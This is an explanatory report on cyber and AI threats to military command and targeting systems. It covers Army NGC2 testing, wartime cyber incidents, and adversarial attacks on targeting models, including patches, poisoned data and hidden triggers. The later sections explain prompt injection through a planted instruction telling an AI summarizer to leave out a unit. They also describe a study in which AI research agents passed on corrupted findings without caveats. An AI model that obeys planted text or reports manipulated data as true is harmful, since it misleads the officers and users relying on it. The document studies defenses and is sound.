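Anduril replied that the memo was an "outdated snapshot" and that it had already dealt with the concerns as part of normal development. Palantir, one of its partners, said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in the Palantir platform. This does not necessarily contradict Chiulli, whose published counts concerned other companies' applications.

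The Army didn't dispute the findings. Its chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, told reporters cited in *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* (Collins, 2025) that the Army had helped the vendor sort the flaws by urgency and "put mitigations in place". A mitigation can reduce a risk without removing the flaw, so his statement is weaker than the article's title. None of the three replies came with a list of fixes or the results of a new test. But the memo does show that the Army's security review worked, since it caught basic problems in a prototype before the Army fielded it widely.

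### Jamming that looked like a fault

The Army spent the first half of 2026 testing how well NGC2 works when connections are lost. In an early test, a simulated jamming threat cut a cavalry squadron off from the division's cloud. The squadron's commander told Defense One (2026) that it could still track the battle and do its job, and that its data merged smoothly with the division's once the link returned. The Army's evaluators were also fairly positive after the January and February exercise. But GAO reports that they hadn't stressed the radio and satellite links to full capacity and had left a review of the system's vulnerabilities for later events.

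Ivy Mass, a division-sized exercise in Colorado in the spring, was much harder. According to Breaking Defense's *Inside the Army's efforts to jam its own forces* (2026), the Army used 11 cyber red-team units and a dozen high-powered jammers, and for the first time combined cyber, jamming, space and GPS threats against the network while units were on the move. Soldiers actually lost their radios, whereas in many exercises a referee only tells them that they have. Domestic rules prohibited real GPS jamming, so the Army used other devices to imitate it.

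The opposing force did best when it only partly jammed the division's communications. Soldiers with a weak connection assumed something was broken and spent their time troubleshooting, whereas when they knew they were under attack, they switched on equipment that could sense the jamming. Lt. Col. John Brasher, who commanded the opposing force, said partial jamming was "more helpful than just shutting it down", because a brigade that has clearly lost its network will find a way around it.

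The operators who ignored a reboot in GAO's 2018 audit made the same mistake. In both cases the equipment failed often enough on its own that an attack didn't stand out. More reliable equipment would make attacks easier to detect, even with no new security features. The Army's developers are also working on algorithms that would help NGC2 users tell an ordinary fault from jamming.

Some of the disruption came from a small device that engineers connected between a vehicle's communications equipment and its cables. It imitated jamming without transmitting anything, so it couldn't disturb civilian networks. According to a team leader interviewed in *Emulating the invisible threat* (Feeney, 2026), soldiers submitted hundreds of reports about overcoming interference, compared with two or three in a typical exercise. The increase doesn't measure how well they coped, because they also faced far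 more interference than usual.

Public accounts mostly leave out the results of the cyber attacks. Breaking Defense mentions that the red teams looked for gaps in the network and spoofed Wi-Fi passwords, but the lessons it reports concern jamming, spacing units apart and equipment. The omission matters because targeting data was passing through the system. Bailey and Walker (2026) report in *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale* that every forward observer, a soldier who finds targets for the artillery, had a device that fed the artillery's map and firing software. They confirm that the red team launched cyber attacks on units, but don't say whether it reached any of this data.

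### The quarantined application

The prototype's final test, Project Convergence Capstone 6, took place in the California desert in July 2026 with about 10,000 soldiers. By then NGC2 combined more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. The Army official in charge told Axios (*How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*) that every application now went through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before it entered the system. If carried out as described, these checks would address one of Chiulli's complaints.

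The clearest sign of progress came during recent testing, when monitoring tools detected unusual behavior in one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators worked out whether an attacker had compromised it. Under the system Chiulli described, probably nobody would have noticed. Axios doesn't report what the investigators concluded. If the application was harmless, the quarantine deprived soldiers of a working tool during an exercise. If it was compromised, the quarantine would have stopped further damage but wouldn't have corrected any false data it had already passed to other applications.

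Security measures also have to be usable in combat. An earlier version of the tablet software made soldiers repeatedly type long passwords in moving vehicles while wearing combat gloves. After commanders complained, vendors changed it so that soldiers log in once and other security checks run in the background. Soldiers are less likely to try to bypass this system, but security depends more on the background checks if an enemy captures a tablet that is still logged in.

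Accounts differ on how well the network held up. AFCEA, a defense electronics association, relayed an upbeat summary in which connectivity stayed strong despite constant interference. DefenseScoop's *'Ready, but not done'* (2026) is based on four days at the exercise and conversations with dozens of soldiers, who described fairly frequent connection problems, overheating hardware and applications that didn't show all the data they needed. Both accounts may be accurate, because a network can work well overall while individual vehicles keep losing their connection. Some soldiers cooled their antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. Others kept maps on whiteboards as a backup that intruders couldn't alter remotely.

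The simulated part of the exercise also had limits. Its director said his team hoped to add a fuller model of cyber and electronic attacks by the next experiment (Borgeson, 2026, *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits*).

On July 29 the Army announced that it was ready to extend NGC2 to more units. The month before, it had chosen Anduril to lead a common data layer for the whole force. *Army leaders* (U.S. Army, 2026) quotes Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, whose division tested the NGC2 prototype, as calling it "functional but not optimized". The public record supports the claim that soldiers can fight with NGC2 under heavy jamming, but it doesn't yet show how the system would fare against a skilled intruder with months to prepare.

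### Six incidents from war

The evidence from wars varies in quality. In the table, "officially attributed" means a government has said on the record who was responsible or acknowledged its own part. "Technically documented" means investigators have published details that other experts can check. "Merely reported" means the claim rests on unnamed officials or inference.

| Incident | Effect | Public evidence |
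|---|---|---|
| US drone video, Iraq, 2008–2009 | Militants watched the video | Merely reported |
| Viasat satellite network, 2022 | Modems stopped working | Officially attributed and technically documented |
| Ukrainian military Android devices, 2023 | Malware copied data | Officially attributed and technically documented |
| Iranian air defenses, June 2025 | Missile launches disrupted | US cyber support officially acknowledged, effect merely reported |
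| Venezuela, January 2026 | Power and radar disrupted | US cyber support officially acknowledged, effects merely reported |
| Iranian communications and sensors, 2026 | Networks disrupted | Officially attributed, not technically documented |

Intercepting video from American drones in Iraq required hardly any skill. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2009 that militants had picked up the unencrypted video with commercial software costing about $26. US forces found recordings on captured laptops. Officials told the newspaper they had no evidence that anyone had taken control of a drone. US officials had known about the weakness since the war in Bosnia in the 1990s, but had assumed that local opponents wouldn't know how to exploit it.

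About an hour before Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on February 24, 2022, an attacker disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems across Europe. Viasat, the American company that owned the network, reported the following month that the intruder had entered through a badly configured remote-access device, reached the part of the network that manages customers' modems and sent commands that overwrote the modems' memory. The modems executed the commands because they were of a legitimate type. The European Union, Britain and the United States blamed Russia in May 2022, and Britain said the main target was probably the Ukrainian military.

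The Viasat attack's effect on the fighting is less clear. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, first spoke of a "really huge loss in communications" at the start of the war. He later said that the military had relied mainly on land lines and used the satellite link as a backup. Technical evidence that establishes how an attack worked rarely shows how much the attack affected a battle.

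In August 2023 cybersecurity agencies from Britain, the United States and three allies published an analysis of malware they called Infamous Chisel. The malware ran on Android devices belonging to the Ukrainian military, searched them for files, including data from military applications, and sent the results to its operators. The agencies attributed it to Sandworm, a hacking unit of Russian military intelligence, and judged its sophistication to be low to medium. Ukraine's security service said that Russian forces had captured tablets on the battlefield and tried to use them to get into military networks, and that it had blocked the attempt.

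### American operations against Iran and Venezuela

In the three most recent cases the United States was the attacker, and nearly all the evidence comes from its own officials. They have reason both to keep their methods secret and to advertise success. According to Foreign Policy, the administration boasted about the operations against Iran's nuclear sites and Venezuela in its March 2026 cyber strategy.

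After American bombers attacked three Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Gen. Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, confirmed only that Cyber Command had supported the strike. Several unnamed officials later told The Record (*US used cyber weapons to disrupt Iranian air defenses during 2025 strikes*) that operators had attacked a separate military system connected to the sites, which helped prevent Iran from launching missiles at the aircraft. The operators targeted one point on a network, such as a router or a server, because this was easier than breaking into a system inside a fortified site. The officials wouldn't name the device, and nobody has published technical evidence.

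If their account is accurate, the attack used a weakness in one system to disable another connected to it, a risk that DOT&E also warns about in American networks. *Control, Alt, Influence*, published by the London defense think tank RUSI, describes a similar case from 2019, when a US cyber attack allegedly took Iranian missile-launch computers offline. Attackers could probably reach such computers only in person or through a supplier, so preparation must have begun long before the attack.

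The role of cyber operations in Venezuela is harder to establish. On January 3, 2026, US forces captured President Nicolás Maduro in Caracas during a blackout. President Trump said the lights had gone out "due to a certain expertise we have", according to Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026), and Caine credited Cyber Command and Space Command with "layering different effects". Neither said outright that hackers had cut the power.

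Other explanations are plausible. RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity* points out that Venezuela's grid had been failing for years and that US forces could have used jamming aircraft and graphite bombs, which short-circuit power equipment. SecurityWeek describes evidence that pointed to a physical attack. It also cites a New York Times report in which unnamed officials said hackers had turned off the power in Caracas and restored it within minutes. Some neighborhoods near the base where Maduro was captured had no power for up to 36 hours, which fits physical damage better. The two kinds of attack may well have happened together. The same officials said cyber attacks had interfered with air defense radar, but jamming can also do this, and the condition of the radars before the raid is unknown.

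Caine was much more direct about the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026. Matishak, in *Cyber Command disrupted Iranian comms, sensors, top general says*, quotes him as saying that space and cyber operations had "effectively disrupted communications and sensor networks". He claimed this left Iran unable to "see, coordinate or respond effectively". That can't be entirely right, because Iranian drones and missiles hit data centers in two Gulf states early in the war. The operations may have slowed or weakened Iran's response, but Caine gave no measurements and didn't separate the effect of cyber attacks from that of space operations.

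Spying may have affected the war more than disruption did. The American Bazaar cites a Financial Times report that Israel had access to nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras and, working with the CIA, used them to target the air strike that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. If this is true, the cameras exposed Iran to a danger that a defender worried only about false data or outages would miss.

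Lawfare argues that cyber attacks can make a significant difference only for a short time once a war has started. But Caine claimed that Cyber Command had kept up its effects throughout the first 57 hours, according to RUSI's *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty*. Both could be true, since 57 hours is a short time in a war that lasted weeks.

### Has altered data caused a wrong strike?

No public case shows an intruder causing a strike on the wrong target by changing data in a C4ISR system. The known or reported effects of all six incidents were spying or disruption. The Viasat attacker did alter the modems' memory, but to disable them rather than to make them carry false information.

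Such attacks may simply be rare. To redirect a strike, an intruder has to find the right record and change it to something believable after the last check but before the weapon is fired. Disabling a network takes less knowledge and works at once. An army that wants to hit a particular place can also usually bomb it, and RUSI considers bombing more certain than a cyber attack.

A successful attack, however, might never become public. Investigators who find wrong coordinates will probably first suspect a tired analyst or an old map, just as the soldiers at Ivy Mass suspected their own equipment. Proving that someone altered the data would require logs, which the early NGC2 prototype didn't keep, and the military would probably classify the result. The lack of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that the danger is small. GAO's audit also provides direct evidence that testers could change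 data in real systems. Planners could reasonably treat data alteration as a demonstrated capability with no confirmed use in a strike.

### Plans to attack C4ISR systems

American commanders fear attacks on their own C4ISR systems and plan similar attacks on their opponents. DOT&E reports that the top-priority mission of the US commander in the Pacific is "counter-C5ISRT", which means disrupting the enemy's C4ISR, cyber and targeting functions. In fiscal year 2025, DOT&E assessed cyber, space and electronic weapons for this purpose, including in rehearsals for joint strikes. It lists deterring China among the aims of the next year's work.

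Chinese military writers have developed a similar idea in more detail. For *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare* (2018), a study for the RAND Corporation, the political scientist Jeffrey Engstrom read Chinese military books and papers on "systems confrontation", the concept of paralyzing an opponent without necessarily destroying its forces. He found that they recommend four kinds of attack:

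- disrupting the flow of information, for example by jamming data links
- disabling essential functions such as command, reconnaissance and firepower
- breaking up the physical network of sites and links that joins these functions together
- upsetting the timing of the opponent's operations, so that it finds, strikes and assesses targets too slowly.

An attacker could achieve the last of these by delaying data, without blocking or altering it. This would be especially damaging to a force that relies on AI to find and strike targets faster than its opponent. Engstrom's sources describe what Chinese officers think they should be able to do, which isn't proof that they can do it.

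The American successes against Iran and Venezuela are an equally uncertain guide to a war with China. Both countries had weaker defenses than China has, and the United States chose when to attack. Erica Lonergan, a cyber policy scholar at a Washington think tank, called them "ideal use cases" in an interview with The Record and said she wouldn't use them to predict what would happen against an opponent like China.

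## How can tampered data mislead a targeting model?

An attacker can mislead a targeting model by changing the scene it analyzes, the data it is trained on or the text it processes. The model then produces the wrong answer itself, so the false target enters the shared record by the normal route, with a valid signature and the right timestamp.

The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a study for the US Air Force, uses the term "AI corruption" for any manipulation of an AI system's data, hardware or software that produces missing or misleading results, stops the system from working or exposes hidden information. The term includes unintentional manipulation, such as fog distorting a camera's picture. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, sorts deliberate attacks into eleven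 types. Several steal information about a model or its training data. The ones most likely to put a false target on a map are evasion, poisoning (which includes hidden triggers) and prompt injection, which uses misleading text.

### How an image detector learns

A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers that record the brightness of each pixel. A detector multiplies and adds these numbers in many layers, using millions of adjustable values called weights. For each object it finds, it produces a box, a label and a score. During training, software compares the detector's output with labels that people supplied, then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After thousands of images, the detector gives high "tank" scores to patterns that usually appeared with that label. After training, the software displays only the boxes whose score passes a threshold, such as 0.5.

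A detector can learn to rely on the background of an image instead of the gun or the tracks, which a person would look for. If most of the tanks in the training photos stood on sand, sand may raise its score for a tank. The detector also gives an answer for unusual images, because models can't reliably detect when an image is unlike anything in their training data.

Small changes to an image can alter a detector's output because the detector adds up many numbers. Suppose a toy detector takes 10,000 pixels with brightness from 0 to 255, multiplies each by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, and adds up the results. Changing every pixel by 2 levels at random typically moves the total by about 2, because most of the changes cancel out. If every change is chosen to lower the total, it falls by 10,000 × 0.01 × 2 = 200. Both images look the same to a person. Real detectors are more complicated, but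 carefully chosen small changes can add up in them too.

### Evasion

Evasion means changing the input to a trained model so that it gives a wrong answer. In the textbook version, the attacker looks for a change δ such that

‖δ‖ ≤ ε and f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

- x is the original image, written as a list of pixel values.
- δ is the change, with one number for each pixel.
- ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, often measured as the largest change to any single pixel.
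- ε is the limit on that size. If ε is 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, no pixel changes by more than about 3 percent of the scale.
- f is the model, so f(x) is its answer for the original image and f(x + δ) its answer for the changed one.

Smith and Ingram reproduce a well-known example from 2013, in which faint noise caused a model to label a school bus an "ostrich", although the picture still looked like a bus. With a printed patch, by contrast, the pixels inside the patch can change by any amount, while the rest of the image stays the same.

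The access an attacker needs depends on where they make the change. They need access to the drone or the network to add noise to the drone's video, but only a printer and access to the vehicle to put a printed pattern on it. Knowing the model helps in both cases. In a "white-box" attack, the attacker knows the model's structure and weights, while in a "black-box" attack they can only send it inputs and see its outputs.

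An operator may see no box around the vehicle, a box with the wrong label or a cluster of false boxes. Someone watching the video might well notice a strange pattern on the vehicle's roof, but an analyst who reviews only boxed objects has no reason to look at a vehicle without a box.

One defense is adversarial training, in which developers add altered, correctly labeled images to the training data. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) also suggests looking for abnormal patterns on vehicles and comparing successive video frames, because a patch may produce odd responses from one frame to the next. Radar gives an independent check, since printed ink doesn't change a vehicle's shape or metal.

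### Printed patterns seen from the air

Physical tests of evasion have produced different results. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes tests on three real cars, filmed from above with printed patterns on or around them. The researchers knew the detector they were attacking. The detector's average score for a car fell by between 25 and 80 percent, depending on the car, the light and the position of the pattern. One white car's score fell by 80 percent in shade on a side street but by only 25 percent in sun in a car park.

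A lower score doesn't always hide a car. With a threshold of 0.5, the model still draws a box around a car whose score drops from 0.9 to 0.6. In the team's digital tests, random patterns also lowered scores, by 22 to 51 percent, compared with 60 to 88 percent for the designed patterns.

Woo and Lee's paper repeats the physical measurements from Du and colleagues' field test and credits them. Its new results are digital, so it does not add a second field test.

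Patches designed to fool an object detector worked much worse in a test in the California desert than in digital images. In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, a study led by the RAND Corporation, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) fixed printed patches four feet square to a Jeep and also laid patches on the ground along its route. A drone filmed the Jeep, mostly from 400 feet, and the researchers ran the video through four versions of a common detector. Pasting the patches into images digitally had cut one version's accuracy score from 0.45 to zero. In 22 video sequences, the researchers couldn't find a single frame in which a printed patch worked as intended.

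Scale is the most likely explanation. Close-up phone photos showed that the printed patches could still cause false detections, but in a digital check, shrinking a patch to 89.5 percent of its size removed its effect. Du and colleagues designed their patterns for the particular street and car park, and varied the patterns' size and angle during the design. Hartnett and colleagues varied the size for only one patch and used training images that didn't match the desert. The two results are therefore compatible, and they suggest that a printed pattern can work when the attacker knows the detector and the viewing conditions, but easily fails otherwise. Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge that they trained their detectors with limited resources and didn't test the conditions systematically.

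Distance also had a strong effect in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026), which tested decals designed using only colors that the researchers' printer could reproduce. In simulated views from almost directly above, a decal succeeded against a model that outlines vehicles 69 percent of the time at 19 to 30 meters, but less than 4 percent of the time at 50 to 63 meters. A longer lens could offset some of the height, because the decal's success depends mainly on how much ground each pixel covers.

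The team then photographed printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles. In 21 pairs of photos at equivalent heights within the simulated range, the decal never fooled the detector. The true success rate could still be as high as 0.133 at 95 percent confidence, found by solving (1 − p)²¹ = 0.05 for p. The test therefore can't rule out the simulated rate of 0.121 that the researchers use for comparison. At that rate, the decal would fail all 21 times in about 7 percent of such tests.

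Shrestha and colleagues also compared each decal with an ordinary one of the same size. Against the four detectors they tested, half or more of the apparent success came from having any decal of that size on the vehicle. Studies without this comparison can make an attack look much stronger than it is.

Several other physical tests also used scale models. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that a camouflage pattern on a 1:18 scale vehicle succeeded 66 to 73 percent of the time against three families of detector. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) reports tests on 1:24 scale cars. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports 100 percent success in a test with a projector and a phone camera, but describes the standard accuracy measure as unreliable because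 the test used so few images. None of these tests involved a full-size military vehicle or a detector known to be in military use.

### Poisoned training data

Poisoning means corrupting the data that a model learns from or looks up. An attacker must be able to edit the training set or publish data that the model's developers will download. Collecting and labeling images is expensive, so many developers use public or commercial datasets and start from models that someone else has trained.

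An enemy can also influence training without breaking into a computer. The National Academies warn that camouflage and deception can corrupt the images a military collects and later uses to retrain its models. If soldiers fine-tune a detector in the field and label an enemy decoy as a tank, the detector will get better at finding decoys, which it will report as tanks. Retraining on recent data keeps a model up to date, but it also gives the enemy some control over what the model learns.

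The operator sees a model that makes more mistakes or often misses one kind of vehicle, which looks like an ordinary weakness. Testers can detect a general decline with images kept out of the training set, provided nobody has tampered with those as well. Other defenses include recording where each image came from, limiting who can change the data and having a second person check a sample of the labels.

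### Hidden triggers

A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is a pattern that a poisoned model associates with a particular answer. The model works normally until the pattern appears. Smith and Ingram describe a 2017 experiment in which a model recognized stop signs correctly but classified one with a small yellow square on it as a speed limit sign.

The attacker must alter the training data or the model before deployment, and later put the trigger in front of the sensor. Developers still see good test results. The model fails only when the trigger is present, showing the operator a confident but wrong label or no box at all.

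The National Academies note that nobody can test every possible trigger, so ordinary testing is a weak defense. They recommend restricting access to the training data and the model, and building monitors to detect failures during use. Testers can then plant a trigger to see whether the monitor detects it. A monitor that measures average performance would probably miss a trigger that appears on only three trucks in a month.

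Changes made after testing can also introduce a trigger. Developers often compress a model so that it runs on a small computer, such as one inside a drone. Smith and Ingram cite research in which attackers exploited compression to change how a model behaves. A clean test of the full-size model is therefore weak evidence that the compressed one is safe, so developers should test the version they will deploy.

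### An experiment with military vehicles

One of the few public studies of poisoning in military detectors comes from TNO, a Dutch research organization. For *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) used public sources to build MilCivVeh, a dataset of 1,456 images containing 2,438 labeled objects in three classes: civilian cars, military trucks and military tanks.

BadDet is an attack that combines poisoning with a trigger. In a modified version, the attacker adds a small patch to some of the training images and changes the labels in those images to a chosen class, in this case "military truck". After training, the patch should make the detector classify other vehicles as military trucks. A civilian car would then appear on the map as a possible target.

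The team trained two common detectors, YOLOv3 and YOLOv10, on data with different shares of poisoned images. The table gives the attacker's best result across nine patch sizes. The F1 score combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real objects that the detector finds. The team measured it on clean images, where the unpoisoned detectors scored 94 to 95.

| Detector | Share of images poisoned | Highest attack success | F1 on clean images in that case |
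|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 10.0% | 87.9 |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 28.9% | 80.1 |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 39.4% | 79.9 |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 52.2% | 71.5 |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 49.5% | 69.1 |

The attack needed a lot of poisoned data and left obvious signs. To poison 30 percent of the training images, an attacker would have to alter about 437 of them if all 1,456 images were used for training. Any test with correctly labeled images would reveal a drop in F1 from 94 to 80.

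The patch itself may have had little effect. The poisoned detectors often mistook vehicles for military trucks in clean images too, sometimes at least as often as in images with the patch. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that the wrong labels probably caused most of the errors. The attack therefore worked mainly as crude poisoning, and the experiment doesn't show that anyone can plant a reliable, well-hidden trigger in a military detector. Attacks that are harder to notice exist for models that classify whole images, and the researchers warn that these would be much more dangerous if adapted to detectors.

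### How AutoDetect finds a patch

AutoDetect, the defense that the TNO team designed, scans a dataset before training. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. The autoencoder was trained on ordinary photos, so it rebuilds ordinary scenes fairly well and strange patches badly. The software measures the rebuilding error in small squares across the image and compares the largest error with those from images known to be clean. It flags the image if that error is unusually large.

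The researchers report AUROC, the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen poisoned image a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. AutoDetect scored 0.941 on the military images and 0.965 and 0.970 on two large civilian datasets. Of the existing methods tested on the military images, the best scored 0.902 there but only 0.633 on the larger civilian dataset.

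These scores come from test sets in which half the images were poisoned. In real datasets, the share would usually be much smaller. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images are poisoned, and a scanner correctly classifies 95 percent of the poisoned images and 95 percent of the clean ones. It will flag 95 poisoned images and 495 clean ones, so about five in six of the images a person then has to inspect will be clean.

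AutoDetect also has trouble with small patches. With its standard settings, it scored only 0.503 on one of the civilian datasets when the patch was 10 pixels wide. The researchers doubt that patches this small affect a detector enough to matter, but in their own attack results, a 10-pixel patch produced the 39.4 percent success rate in the table, the highest at that level of poisoning.

The study has other limits. The method needs some images from the target domain known to be clean (99 in the military test). It detects patches, so it would miss an attack that changes only labels, and Smith and Ingram cite work showing that changed labels alone can plant a trigger. The team inserted every patch digitally, and most of the military photos show vehicles from ground level, while targeting models often work from aerial images.

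### Misleading text

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and it can't always distinguish between them. In prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in the material. For example, a document could contain an instruction for any AI system reading it to leave a certain unit out of its summary.

An attacker only needs a way to get text into something the model will read, not an account or any knowledge of the model's weights. A military model may summarize social media posts, captured documents or intercepted messages, all of which an enemy can write. The summary will read fluently, and the officer who asked for it will see no sign that anything is missing unless they also read the sources.

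The harm can go beyond a bad summary if the model can search files, send messages or run programs. Smith and Ingram describe a flaw in Microsoft 365's Copilot assistant that could have let data leak through documents used to guide the model. They recommend checking inputs, monitoring the model and limiting how much it can do by itself, which would reduce the risk but not remove it. Linking summaries to the original reports would also make omissions easier to find, but only if somebody opens the links.

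### Corrupted datasets and AI research agents

False information can mislead a model even if it contains no hidden instruction. The best evidence comes from civilian research. *Distributed Denial of Science* (Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026) tested whether AI agents that look for their own data would accept corrupted datasets. The researchers altered real datasets on five topics, including hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars, added misleading descriptions, and placed the altered versions in private repositories that looked public to the agents.

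The team ran three agents a total of 450 times: Anthropic's Claude Code (using Opus 4.7), OpenAI's Codex (using GPT-5.5) and Google's Gemini CLI (using Gemini 3.1 Pro). Without being pointed to a particular dataset, the agents retrieved the corrupted one in 84 percent of runs. In 49.56 percent of runs (223), their final report presented the false finding without any caveat. That share ranged from 31 percent for Codex to 62 percent for Gemini. The agents flagged the manipulation in only 6 percent of runs.

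Datasets altered to contradict a true finding misled the agents about as well as those altered to exaggerate it. Sometimes an agent found both the original and the corrupted version and criticized the original, so more sources didn't always correct the error. Telling the agents to be more critical made the attack succeed less often because they chose different datasets, but it didn't help them recognize the manipulation.

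Checking provenance, the record of where data came from and what was done to it, helped a great deal. When Gyevnár and colleagues told the agents in further runs to behave like rigorous scientists, the attack still fully succeeded about 17 percent of the time. When the agents also audited the data's provenance, the attack never fully succeeded, and they detected the manipulation in 77 percent of runs. For the audit, the agents looked for papers that used the dataset, signs of how others had received it, statistical oddities and conflicts with related datasets. The audit also included a warning about poisoning.

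The agents still used the corrupted data in 40 percent of the 150 audited runs, but the attacker never fully succeeded. A true rate of full success as high as about 2 percent would also be consistent with this result, and the runs covered only five topics.

These experiments matter for targeting because military analysts also use AI to search large collections of reports, some of them from public sources. The audit may not work as well on those reports. Conflicts with related datasets were among the best warning signs, but an intelligence unit may have only one source on a hidden launcher. It also can't look up which published papers have used a secret report. But it is harder to add false data to a closed military database than to a public website.

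### How much does this matter in war?

Skeptics argue that laboratory attackers have unrealistic advantages, because they often know the model's weights and can test a pattern thousands of times before using it. The National Academies found that attacks requiring unimpeded access to a model are "unlikely to be practical" against fielded Air Force systems with normal protections. They expected ordinary software and network flaws to remain the main way attackers reach AI components.

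Attackers can also use simple decoys and camouflage. Hartnett and colleagues point out that these already cause false and missed detections, so a specially designed pattern is useful only if it works better. A net over a truck works against many models and human observers, whatever the detector's weights. A printed pattern may hide the truck from one model but make it more noticeable to people, so it is most useful when a model decides which images people look at.

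Attackers may not need the actual model. The National Academies note that an attack developed on an accessible model can work on another one, which researchers call transfer. Militaries increase this risk when they build on public models and datasets, because an enemy can download the same ones. An enemy may also recover a model from a captured drone. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, a single camouflage pattern worked against three families of detector, which supports the argument, although the test used a scale model.

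However, these attacks often transfer poorly to other models. Shrestha and colleagues designed a decal for one model and tested it on a second that shared part of its design. The decal raised the success rate by 15 percentage points on the first model and by 3 on the second, compared with an ordinary decal. They also found that a printed decal is much less powerful than an attack tailored to one image. In a small comparison, a decal that had to work on every vehicle removed only 3 percent of the vehicle pixels outside its own area. An unrestricted pattern made for a single frame removed 47 percent, but an attacker who prints a decal can't choose which frame it will appear in.

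The public evidence favors the skeptics on printed patterns seen from the air, but their case is weaker for poisoned data and misleading text. Those attacks don't depend on the viewing angle, and an attacker can prepare them far from the battlefield, in places where developers and analysts already look for material. It is still unknown whether they would change an actual strike. The National Academies found that researchers didn't yet understand how attacks affect people and AI working together, and nearly all the experiments described here measured only a model's output.

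The US Air Force was slow to prepare. In September 2021, Defense One's *Vulnerabilities May Slow Air Force's Adoption of Artificial Intelligence* quoted Lt. Gen. Mary O'Brien, then the Air Force's intelligence chief, warning against assuming that finished AI systems face no threat. When an officer asked her which Air Force organization defended its algorithms, she said there wasn't one. Two years later, the National Academies were still urging the service to extend zero trust to all its AI systems, because the Pentagon was applying it only to office and enterprise networks.

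### What defenses cost

Making a model harder to fool often makes it less accurate on normal images. The National Academies reported this trade-off in 2023 and added that researchers didn't understand its size even on standard test images. Defenses also tend to target known attacks. A detector trained to ignore one kind of patch may still fail on a new kind, and heavy adversarial training could reveal to an enemy which attacks the defenders prepared for.

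Certified defenses mathematically guarantee that no change within a limited area of an image can alter the model's answer. They have traditionally required much more computing and reduced accuracy on unaltered images. The National Academies cite work showing that a newer type of image model lessens both problems. The guarantee still applies only to the kind and size of change that the designers specified, so it doesn't cover a net over a whole vehicle.

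Extra checks take time. For example, a detector that needs 30 milliseconds per frame can process about 33 frames a second, and adding a check of the same length on the same computer cuts this to about 17. The lower rate could matter when the target is a moving truck, though it may not for a parked one. Scanning training data is easier to fit in because it happens before deployment, but it can still take a lot of memory or time. One method that the TNO team tried needed more than 100 gigabytes of memory on the large datasets. The team tested another on only part of the data because a full run would have taken more than a week.

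A stricter alarm threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more attacks. The right setting depends on what happens after an alarm. If an analyst can check the original image in ten seconds, frequent false alarms may be tolerable. If every alarm removes a sensor from the common operating picture, an enemy could deprive the headquarters of sensor data by setting off alarms, without fooling the model.

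## How accurate are AI-derived targets when no one is attacking?

AI models also propose wrong targets when no enemy interferes, often because of the same weaknesses that attackers exploit. A detector that relies on the sand behind a tank to recognize it will do badly when the tank is on grass. The Pentagon keeps most of its error rates secret, so the public evidence is mainly a few old measurements, officials' statements about speed, and one before-and-after comparison of air strikes.

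### Why a 95 percent accurate detector can be mostly wrong

Suppose a detector examines 10,000 objects in drone video, of which 100 are military vehicles and the rest are cars, tractors and sheds. The detector finds 90 percent of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 5 percent of everything else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Civilian | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
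| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Of the 585 flagged objects, 90 are military and 495 are civilian, so precision, the share of flagged objects that are military, is about 15 percent.

The detector's maker could still truthfully advertise 95 percent accuracy, because it classifies 90 + 9,405 = 9,495 of the 10,000 objects correctly. Nearly all of those are civilian objects that it left unflagged. A program that never flagged anything would be 99 percent accurate but would find no targets.

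Precision also depends on the share of objects in view that are military. If half of the 10,000 objects were military, as in video of an armored column, the same detector would make 4,500 correct detections and 250 false ones, a precision of about 95 percent. Precision measured on a test range full of tanks will therefore be much higher than precision over a town. To reach 90 percent precision in the original scene while still finding 90 vehicles, the detector could wrongly flag only 10 of the 9,900 civilian objects, a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 percent instead of 5 percent.

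This is one reason to trust the same model more at sea than in a city. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote *Project Maven*, a 2026 history of the program, gave another in an interview (Hendrix, 2026, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*). People in the US military told her they would accept more risk at sea, because a weapon that misses there hits water. If merchant ships have had time to leave, most of the remaining ships are military and false alarms are rarer, though some of those may be American.

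### The Air Force recognizer

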